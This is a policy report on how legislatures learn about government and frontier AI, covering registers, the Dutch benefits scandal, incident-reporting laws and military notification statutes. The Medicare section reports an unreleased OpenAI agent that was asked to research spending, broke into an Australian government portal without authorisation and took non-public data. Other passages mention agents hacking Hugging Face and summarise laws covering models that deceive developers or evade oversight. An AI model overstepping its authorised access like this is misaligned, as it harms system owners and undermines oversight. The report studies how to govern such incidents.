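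Britain began with a voluntary scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A public body that follows it publishes a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. In February 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central departments, by policy, not by statute. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee pointed out in March 2025 that the public site had held 33 records that January. In a National Audit Office survey in late 2023, 32 of 87 government bodies said they already used AI. The comparison is rough, because some of their tools would fall outside the standard and the survey missed some bodies. The site has grown since, but for most of the mandatory policy's first year, a member of Parliament who relied on the records would have seen only a small part of what departments were doing.

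The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. It covers ordinary algorithms as well as AI, which avoids disputes over what counts as AI. Registration was not legally required when the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024. Agencies reported 433 AI systems in that survey, and only 5% of them were in the register. This is the clearest comparison between a register and the systems known to exist, because the auditors got the total from the agencies rather than inferring it from the register.

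The European Union's AI Act creates an EU-wide database in which suppliers must register most high-risk systems and public bodies must register their use of them. A public body may not use such a system if the supplier has not registered it. These duties do not apply yet, so there is no meaningful count of registered systems to compare with the number in use.

The database will list high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that the public cannot see, with fewer details than the public entries contain. Only the European Commission and certain national supervisory authorities may open this section. The Act gives no such access to the European Parliament or to national parliaments. Police forces have a fair argument for keeping their methods from the people they investigate, but it doesn't apply to a parliamentary committee that can keep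 a secret. Faulty systems in these areas can also do some of the most serious harm to people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government set up its register partly because of a scandal over childcare benefits. The tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International later reported that these officials received no explanation of why the model had given a family a high score.

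If parents under review could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit, even when the amount in doubt was small. Tens of thousands of parents faced demands, many for tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs.

Parliament learned about this gradually. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the authority for how it treated a group of more than 200 families. Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions over the next few years. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the risk model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator, and that this was discriminatory. By then the model had been running for about seven years. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" that December,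 and the government resigned in January 2021.

An entry in a public register could well have exposed the discrimination earlier. US agencies now have to list the demographic variables their models use, and under the same rule a truthful entry in 2013 would have included nationality. A journalist or an advocacy group would probably have noticed. The authority could have replied that nationality affects who is entitled to benefits, which is partly true, but it would have had to defend the choice in public.

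The entry might well never have appeared. Agencies often withhold details of fraud detection on the grounds that cheats could use them, and most registers allow this. An entry might also have been falsely reassuring. The authority could have written, accurately, that the model only selected applications and that an official reviewed each one, leaving readers unaware that the official had no idea what to look for.

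The financial ruin would not have shown up at all. It came from a harsh reading of the benefits law, which the courts upheld for years, and from fraud teams treating whole groups of parents as suspects. The inquiry partly blamed parliament for its role in making the law. A tax authority lawyer had warned in a 2017 internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate some of the families, but parliament did not see the memo until 2020. Members could have learned more from a few yearly figures, such as how many families the model flagged, how many of them had done anything wrong, and how many appealed. None of the registers described here makes such figures a standard part of an entry.

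### Reports to Congress that AI drafts

Legislatures usually get yearly figures from mandated reports, and in the United States AI has begun to write some of these. The best-known claim about the practice is Emil Michael's, that a report could take five hours instead of 200. His claim looks more like an illustration than a measurement in the transcript of the event where he made it, Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). Michael was listing things employees could do with a chatbot, starting with job descriptions. He then imagined an official with a yearly report to write, who could "load all the papers onto it" and ask for a draft. He did not name a report or explain where the numbers came from.

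The interviewer asked about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models sometimes present as fact. Michael answered that "there's risks in everything". He said that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training with Google and that the department had written clear policies, which he compared with its rules for using a web browser. He did not mention any special check for documents that go to Congress.

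The case for AI drafting is strongest when the alternative is a late report or none. The short-staffed team whose AI-drafted report Jacob Glassman praised was in that position. The department had lost many experienced people to a resignation program, according to DefenseScoop, and Glassman did not want to tell Congress that it would get no report. The team finished in about a week. Much of a typical report is also compilation, such as merging updates from a dozen offices into one format, which a model can do well and a committee gains nothing from having an official do by hand.

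The work of writing a report has value apart from the text. Someone writing one by hand has to call the program office, notice that two sets of figures disagree, and find out which is right. Departments sometimes discover their own problems this way. An AI model given a stack of documents can point out contradictions in them, but it can't identify a failure that nobody wrote down. If the stack includes last year's report, the new one may repeat its claims in better prose.

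The savings are also small for an organization of the Pentagon's size. If each of the roughly 1,400 reports it owes took 200 hours, the total would be 280,000 hours a year, or about 140 people working full time in a department of more than 3 million. The Pentagon has enough staff to keep people on the reports that matter most and leave the routine ones to AI.

Congress can't easily tell which reports were drafted with AI. The Pentagon files no public inventory, and civilian agencies can report AI-written first drafts as one of the 20 common uses, without listing the documents. A committee could use the law that requires a report to make the department state which parts AI drafted, attach the source papers, and name an official who has checked the figures against them. Even if the checking took 50 hours, a report that once took 200 hours would take only 55.

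## Reports from AI developers, and how little reaches legislators

Inventories and agency reports cover AI that governments have chosen to use. A company usually still owns the model, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, and a company's AI can also break into the computers of a government that never bought it. Often only the company knows that something has gone wrong. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. All three laws send the reports to executive officials and guarantee legislators only a yearly summary.

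### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Few events qualify. Three of the four kinds involve harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer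 to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this only if it happened outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and materially raised the catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". If a model helped choose the targets in a lawful US strike that killed 60 people, its developer would probably have nothing to report to California under that definition.

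Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models inside the company and send the state a summary, normally every three months. These summaries could be the most useful documents, because developers often use a model internally before they release it. They are also the hardest for legislators to see, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

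Incident reports can be shared a little more widely. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The same goes for reports from company whistleblowers. But neither office has to pass on anything, and the state's public records law does not apply to the reports. The Legislature is guaranteed only an annual report of anonymized and aggregated incidents, starting on January 1, 2027, according to the legislative analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

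Aggregate reporting is a reasonable way to inform the public without exposing a company's secrets, but it is of little use for oversight. A legislator who reads that developers reported four incidents will not know whether any of them involved the model the state's benefits agency uses. A committee could ask for the underlying reports, but by then the incidents might be a year old.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and has a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office must publish annual reports on AI safety risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. It is less clear whether legislators will see individual incident reports.

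Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The law also requires yearly independent audits of large developers. The developer sends a redacted audit report to the same two offices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

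Illinois will also produce a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated incidents. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), published before the governor signed the bill, dates the first report to January 2028, while Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, gives January 2029. If the later date is right, Illinois legislators could wait two years after the law takes effect for their first summary. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois are an improvement for officials who have to respond to an incident, but they don't help legislators who are waiting for the yearly report.

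### The federal bills

Federal law puts no comparable duty on developers, and two bills would address this in different ways. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before deploying them, and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. The department would also give Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which would help members write a law. But the bill is mainly about testing models, and Congress would learn about incidents from it only indirectly.

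In September 2026 its sponsors were still pressing for a vote, writing to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the November election, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

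The other bill is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June. It would require developers to report an incident to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of learning about it. The secretary would decide which models and developers the requirement covers.

The bill's list of reportable events is much broader than California's, and most of the events need not involve harm. Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems. They would also have to report newly found abilities that could seriously help someone attack important software or build a weapon of mass destruction, as well as near misses in which the developer avoided serious harm only by luck.

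Moran's bill also differs from the state laws by requiring the secretary to inform congressional leaders of every report, within 48 hours if it shows an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise. The ten recipients would be the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. Of all these laws and bills, Moran's contains the clearest duty to tell legislators about individual incidents.

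The list of recipients has some odd omissions. It leaves out the chairs of the two armed services committees, although the Pentagon is probably the government's most consequential user of these models. It also leaves out the senior minority members of every committee, so Raskin and Garcia would still have had to write to the president if the bill had been law. The secretary would only have to "inform" the ten leaders of a report, which could mean a summary over the phone.

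The duty also depends on what the developer knows, and a developer may see little of how its model behaves on a classified military network. If so, the military would learn of an incident first, and the bill does not require the military to report it.

LegiScan shows that Moran's bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced and has no amendments or cosponsors. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

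Other proposals could change reporting more. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and create a public registry of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It would also have GAO report every year on whether the companies that audit AI developers remain independent of them. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. If the override covered the three state laws, state legislators would lose even their yearly summaries.

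### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating the agent, an unreleased model without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent saw personal information.

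The Australian government later gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting, fills in some of the gaps. The dates below are in Australian time, which is why other accounts date the breach to June 18.

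| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had learned of the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | The company |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | The company |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check | One agency's security team |
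| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | Government security specialists |
| About September 19 | Word reaches the prime minister's office | The head of government's staff |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | Parliament and the public |
| October 6 | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee | Parliament, in more detail |
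| November 23 | The government tables the emails and texts | Parliament, with documents |

Parliament seems to have learned of the breach when the public did, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, then waited another 29 to send its email. The prime minister's office found out nine days after that, and the public five days later.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay at the October hearing. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". That is a common and understandable reason for delay, but the company had an obvious chance to speak sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier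 in September. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach.

California's law was already in force in June, but it would not have required OpenAI to report the breach as a critical safety incident. The breach did not kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the law had covered the breach, its 15-day limit would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before the email, but the report would have gone to an office in California.

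The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Under a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 15. But Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the breach would very likely have fallen outside all three laws.

Moran's bill probably would have covered the incident if the secretary had designated the model, because the bill covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems. It exempts behavior that a developer provokes with a test designed for that purpose, but that exemption probably would not have applied, because OpenAI had asked the model for research on medical spending. OpenAI would have had to report by August 19, 22 days before it sent the email. It could have sent an incomplete report, because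 the bill requires the secretary to allow for missing facts and accept later updates.

The report would have gone to Washington, though, and the bill doesn't require the secretary to tell a foreign government. If Australia had had the same law, with its own ministers and parliamentary leaders in place of the American ones, the deadline would have depended on whether officials saw an ongoing risk. If officials had seen one, because the hole in the website was still open, parliamentary leaders would have heard by August 21, more than a month before Albanese's announcement. If officials had treated the breach as over, they could have waited until September 18, six days before the announcement.

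None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, since each starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of test and training runs in response to a separate incident in July, in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. A law could require developers to check their agents' activity within a set time, which would cost money but address the largest part of the delay.

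A reporting law could also name the office that receives the report. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the email remained there for almost 36 hours. Confirming that the flaw was real took up some of the nine days. Any agency would have to do this, but the prime minister's office did not need to wait for the confirmation.

Parliament responded fairly well after the announcement. Its joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in public within two weeks, although Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologized, promised that the company would notify affected parties immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The government also tabled documents that Senator Fatima Payman had requested. It is considering mandatory reporting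 of AI-related security incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome. It is still unclear whether Parliament would receive any of that information.

### What an outside evaluator could see

The Medicare breach was a distinct event with a date, but some of the most important information about a developer concerns trends, such as how fast its models are improving. Suppose a developer let an outside evaluator study its internal data, and the evaluator concluded that the developer's models were improving much faster than before because AI was helping with the research. If the developer then removed most of the evidence from the published report, a legislator could read the conclusion but not check the reasoning behind it.

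In SB 53, the California Legislature required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But the developer writes the summary, and the law does not require the developer to publish what the evaluators wrote.

How fast AI models improve affects ordinary oversight as well as debates about the distant future. If models improve twice as fast, a yearly report on the ones an agency uses will be out of date sooner, and by the fall the agency may have replaced a model that was tested for safety in the spring.

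Probably none of the reporting laws would bring the missing evidence to a legislature. Faster research is not a critical safety incident under California's law. It might appear in the quarterly summaries of internal risk, but legislators have no right to see those. If a developer redacts a public document that California requires, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A committee could ask for that version. But an outside assessment that a company commissions or permits by choice is not clearly one of the required documents.

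Moran's bill comes closer because it lists evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research, but it counts only what a model has shown "when unprompted". A company whose researchers ask the model for help could argue that it has nothing to report.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have several good reasons to keep these reports from the public. Describing an open security hole helps attackers exploit it. In the Medicare case, the government also wanted secrecy, at least for a while. The tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors, and publishing a faster method could speed up the whole industry, including its least careful companies.

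A company that expects its report to be used against it in court will have its lawyers write the report, and they will include as little as they can. Moran's bill would therefore bar the use of a report in court against the company that filed it. It would also forbid governments to use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it, except to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty itself. These protections are generous to developers, but they may be worth granting to get candid reports, and anyone harmed could still sue using evidence from elsewhere.

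These are reasons not to publish, but a developer could still brief a committee in private. Congress already has cleared committees that receive military and intelligence secrets, most of them more dangerous than a training method. The worry that rivals will copy a method hardly applies to briefing a senator in a secure room.

The reply has some weak points. The Constitution protects what members of Congress say in debate, so a company could not sue a senator for reading its trade secrets aloud on the Senate floor. Trade secrets are also not classified unless the government has a basis for classifying them, and committees would need separate rules for handling them. Leaks happen, though a company that shares the same material with an outside evaluator has already accepted some of that risk.

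The reply is even weaker for state legislatures, which generally have no cleared committees and few staff who could interpret a technical report. Yet the binding laws are state laws. California could start without new legislation, because the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services are already allowed to send the Legislature individual incident reports. They could agree with legislative leaders on who will receive the reports, how soon, and under what secrecy rules.

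## What US law already requires Congress to be told about military and intelligence AI

Several statutes require the executive branch to tell Congress's cleared committees about dangerous activities, but none of the main ones mentions AI. Congress wrote them to learn about covert action, killings of specific people, attacks on foreign computers and the start of wars. A committee therefore learns about an AI system through these statutes only if someone uses it for one of these purposes, and even then the notice may not mention the AI.

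### The main notification statutes

Most of the notices go to the defense committees (armed services and appropriations in both chambers) and the intelligence committees (one in the House and one in the Senate). The Title 10 entries below follow the official text published in August 2025.

| Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | Before the action starts, with exceptions | Intelligence committees, or the "Gang of Eight" leaders | The president's written finding, including which agencies take part |
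| Operation to kill or capture specific people, to defend US or partner forces, or to rescue someone (10 U.S.C. 130f) | 48 hours after the operation | Defense committees | Written notice, with no required contents |
| Sensitive military cyber operation (10 U.S.C. 395) | 48 hours after the operation | Defense committees | Written notice, with no required contents |
| Use of a cyber weapon (10 U.S.C. 396) | 48 hours after the use | Defense committees | Written notice, with no required contents |
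| Legal review of a cyber weapon (10 U.S.C. 396) | Every quarter | Defense committees | Combined results of the reviews |
| Any offensive or significant defensive military cyber operation (10 U.S.C. 484) | Every quarter | Defense committees | Briefing on operations, legal authorities and readiness |
| Sending forces into hostilities, or into a foreign country equipped for combat (War Powers Resolution, 50 U.S.C. 1543) | 48 hours | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Circumstances, legal authority, expected scope and duration |
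| Incident in which US forces take part in an attack or hostilities (50 U.S.C. 1543a) | 48 hours after the incident, with exceptions | Defense committees and both foreign affairs committees | Legal authority, date, place, forces involved, casualties |

Congress normally hears in advance only about covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. No agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has made the finding. In an emergency, the president may decide before putting the finding in writing, but must write it within 48 hours.

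In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests," the president can limit notice of a finding to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the four party leaders of the two chambers and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must still tell the other committee members that the finding exists and give them a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or give the Gang of Eight written reasons for continuing to withhold it. The president can also act without advance notice, as long as the committees are informed "in a timely fashion" and given an explanation. The statute does not set a deadline in days.

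Notifying only a few leaders can leave Congress with little information. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that observers of an earlier period described such notices as "oral, often cursory". In 2010, Congress added a requirement that it receive covert action findings in writing. But the law, as reproduced on CounselStack, expressly does not require the committees' approval before a covert action starts.

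A finding need not reveal much about AI. It must name every agency with a significant part in the action and disclose whether third parties will take part. Government contractors do not count as third parties, so a company that supplies the AI model under contract could go unmentioned. The president must also notify the committees of any "significant change" to an approved action, and replacing a team of human hackers with an AI agent might well be one. The statute's factors for judging whether a new undertaking is significant, such as the risk of loss of life, the cost and the likely diplomatic damage, do not include autonomy.

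Most of the military statutes require notice only after the event. The U.S. Code provision on sensitive military operations covers a strike on a named militant, but it would cover a strike on a missile launcher only if the forces acted in defense of themselves or a partner. Congress may therefore have received few notices under it about the 13,000 targets that Maven helped the military strike in the war with Iran. The provision is broader than when Congress passed it in 2013, when it covered only operations outside theaters of major hostilities. For several years before December 2021, it also excluded Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq.

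The test for cyber operations is more complicated. Under the U.S. Code, an operation is "sensitive" if the armed forces carry it out against a terrorist group or a country that the United States is not openly fighting, and if it carries at least a medium risk of consequences such as damage beyond the target, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The secretary of defense can also treat any other such operation as sensitive. A cyberattack on Iran during an openly acknowledged war would need no notice under this provision.

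The separate U.S. Code provision on cyber weapons has no exception for open war. If a military department has approved a tool for use as a weapon, the Pentagon must report each use within 48 hours. Every quarter, it must also report the results of its legal reviews, but only in aggregate. A committee could learn that every review that quarter was favorable without learning that one of the tools chose its own targets.

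Operations that meet neither test are covered in a quarterly briefing to Congress. The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon's policy chief, the head of US Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or their deputies, to give the briefing. It covers every offensive operation of the previous quarter, including clandestine ones, and the presidential directives behind them.

### Title 10 and Title 50

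The U.S. Code groups federal laws by subject into numbered titles. Title 10 contains the laws on the armed forces, and Title 50 contains most of the laws on intelligence. Officials use "Title 10" and "Title 50" to mean military and intelligence authority, although Title 50 also contains the War Powers Resolution, which is about the military.

An operation's legal authority determines which committees hear about it. A secret military cyberattack on another country can look like covert action, but the covert action statute excludes "traditional" military activities, and lawyers argued for years about which operations were traditional.

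In 2018, Congress largely settled how the law classifies clandestine military operations in cyberspace. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, they count as traditional military activities. The president or the secretary of defense must authorize each operation, and it must serve one of several listed purposes, such as deterring attacks on the United States or carrying out an approved military plan. The list could probably cover most operations the Pentagon would want to run.

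A Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer and an Army officer could therefore send the same AI agent against the same foreign server, both hoping nobody would trace it to the United States. The CIA operation would need a presidential finding, and the intelligence committees would normally hear about it beforehand. The Army operation could go ahead on the defense secretary's authority, and the defense committees would hear about it afterwards.

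There are good reasons for some of this. The defense committees write Cyber Command's budget and know its work, and a military unit that has to respond to an attack may not have time to wait for a presidential finding. Some members sit on both sets of committees. But the executive can often choose which organization carries out an operation, and that choice also determines which committees oversee it and whether they hear about it in time to object.

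*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) criticizes the military side of this arrangement for requiring notice within two days of a strike on one person but letting one briefing cover three months of cyber operations. The paper overlooks the 48-hour notices for sensitive cyber operations and cyber weapons, so the contrast is weaker than it suggests. The criticism still holds for operations that the Pentagon rates as low-risk and carries out with tools it doesn't classify as weapons.

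One likely example is preparatory work, in which a military enters an enemy's networks before a conventional attack to map them or leave software there for later. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the notice requirement for sensitive cyber operations would not change the oversight of such preparation. Congress has since rewritten the definition of a sensitive operation, so some preparatory work may now qualify, but only if it is meant to affect the target and carries enough risk.

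### An AI agent attacks a naval base

Suppose that on January 4, 2027, US officials release an AI agent into the network of a foreign naval base. They tell it to disable the fuel pumps but let it choose its route and tools. It finishes the same day. What Congress hears depends on who ran the operation and how they classified it.

| How the government runs the operation | Who hears, and when | What they receive |
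| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA covert action | Intelligence committees, before January 4 | The president's finding |
| CIA covert action with restricted access | Gang of Eight, before January 4 | The finding; other committee members get a general description |
| Military operation outside open war, with at least one risk rated medium or high | Defense committees, by January 6 | Written notice, then a briefing after the quarter ends |
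| Military operation that is low-risk or part of an open war, using an approved cyber weapon | Defense committees, by January 6 | Written notice that the military used the weapon, then a briefing after the quarter ends |
| Military operation that is low-risk or part of an open war, using a tool not approved as a weapon | Defense committees, after March 31 | A briefing that covers the whole quarter |

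The War Powers Resolution probably would not apply to software on a foreign server, because its reporting duty begins when the president introduces "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities or foreign territory. The newer U.S. Code provision on individual incidents covers any "attack" that involves US forces. A cyberattack might count, but the provision doesn't define "attack."

If the agent only copies documents, an intelligence agency would need no finding, because covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The agency would have only the general duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", which, according to PolicyRisk's summary, includes major planned operations. It could reasonably think that another theft of documents is too routine to report, even if a new kind of software carries it out.

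AI makes some of these rules harder to apply. The deadline for reporting a sensitive cyber operation is 48 hours "following such operation", which is clear enough for an attack that lasts an afternoon. But an AI agent might stay in a network for six months, moving between machines, and the Pentagon could argue that the operation isn't over and the 48 hours haven't begun. The cyber weapons rule is clearer because its deadline runs from the use of the weapon.

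The risk ratings are also less dependable for an agent that picks its own methods, because planners have less basis for estimating its side effects than those of a tool that does the same thing every time. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal had been asked only to research medical spending. The Pentagon must report any operation that turns out to cause medium or high collateral effects, whatever the planners expected, but someone has to notice the damage first. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

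The covert action statute deals with this problem somewhat better. Agencies have to keep the intelligence committees informed of "significant failures", so the CIA would have to tell the committees if its AI agent spread from the naval base to a hospital. But nothing requires the agency to explain that the software made the decision itself.

### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons have their own approval process, but it comes from a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, rather than a statute. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a 2012 policy, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

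A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The officials check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot keep to its limits of time and place, and that lawyers have reviewed it. In the second review, they also check the results of realistic tests.

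The directive deals with changes after approval better than most AI rules do. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. A committee would learn a lot from a similar rule for systems such as Maven, whose uses have changed far more than those of most weapons.

Weapons exempt from the senior reviews include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but a legislator could not tell from the hardware which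 rules applied.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define the phrase, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to tell Congress about it. In October 2023, nine months after the current text took effect, the Pentagon was keeping quiet about the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

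The executive branch can also rewrite the whole process without a vote in Congress. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also means the rules a committee studied last year may no longer apply.

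A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger to US troops and allies if the new text sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the judgment commanders could exercise (Gallego, 2026). Such a letter does not oblige the department to explain a policy change before making it.

The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year. Officials must report those waivers to the president's assistants for science and technology and for national security, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), but this reporting requirement does not include Congress.

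### What recent defense laws have added

Congress has used the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to learn more about how the Pentagon applies the directive. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees when it changes the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act appears to require notice of waivers.

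The notice of waivers may be the most useful of these, because a committee would learn from it about weapons that had skipped the normal checks. The notice of changes comes after the Pentagon has adopted the new text, when members can influence it only by passing a law. The regular reports and the notice of waivers depend on how the Pentagon classifies a weapon. If officials call it semi-autonomous, it needs neither senior approval nor a waiver, so there may be nothing to report.

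The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities. The agent that attacked the naval base would need a legal review if the military intended it as a weapon, but it would not go before the three senior officials, no matter how freely it chose its targets. This exclusion is odd because software can copy itself and spread, which a missile cannot do.

Other parts of these acts affect military AI less directly. Section 1230 of the fiscal 2024 act created the 48-hour reports on individual attacks and hostilities. The fiscal 2025 act replaced the Pentagon's monthly counterterrorism briefings to the defense committees with quarterly ones that also cover irregular warfare and "other sensitive activities".

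Section 1523 of the fiscal 2024 act comes closest to a duty to report on AI that supports decisions. It required the Pentagon's AI office to assemble data on foreign networks for planning cyber operations and warning of military activity, and to apply AI to that data. The office must brief both the defense and the intelligence committees on this work at least twice a year. Few of the other reporting duties give both groups the same information. But Section 1523 covers only one program, and the briefings are about its implementation, so the office does not have to report the AI's errors.

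A Senate version of the fiscal 2027 act would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### Planning, target selection and analysis

Nearly all these duties apply to operations or weapons, and much of the AI that the military and intelligence agencies use is neither. Maven helps choose targets, but a person approves the strike and another system carries it out. The directive covers only weapons, and it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds and ranks the possible targets, as long as an operator selects the ones to engage. Maven could therefore generate most of the targets in a war without needing a senior review.

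The notices sent after a strike would not fill this gap. If the rule on individual incidents covered the US strike on the Iranian elementary school, the Pentagon had to report the date, place, forces involved and number of civilian casualties. It did not have to report whether software had proposed the school as a target, how long anyone spent checking, or how often the same software had been wrong before. A committee would need those facts to judge whether the strike was an isolated mistake or the result of a fault that could recur.

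The use of planning tools is even less likely to trigger a reporting requirement. A commander might ask a chatbot how an enemy would respond to a blockade and then decide against one. Because no operation takes place, no one has to notify Congress, even though the chatbot may have shaped the decision. If the commander goes ahead, the notice will describe the blockade rather than the chatbot's advice.

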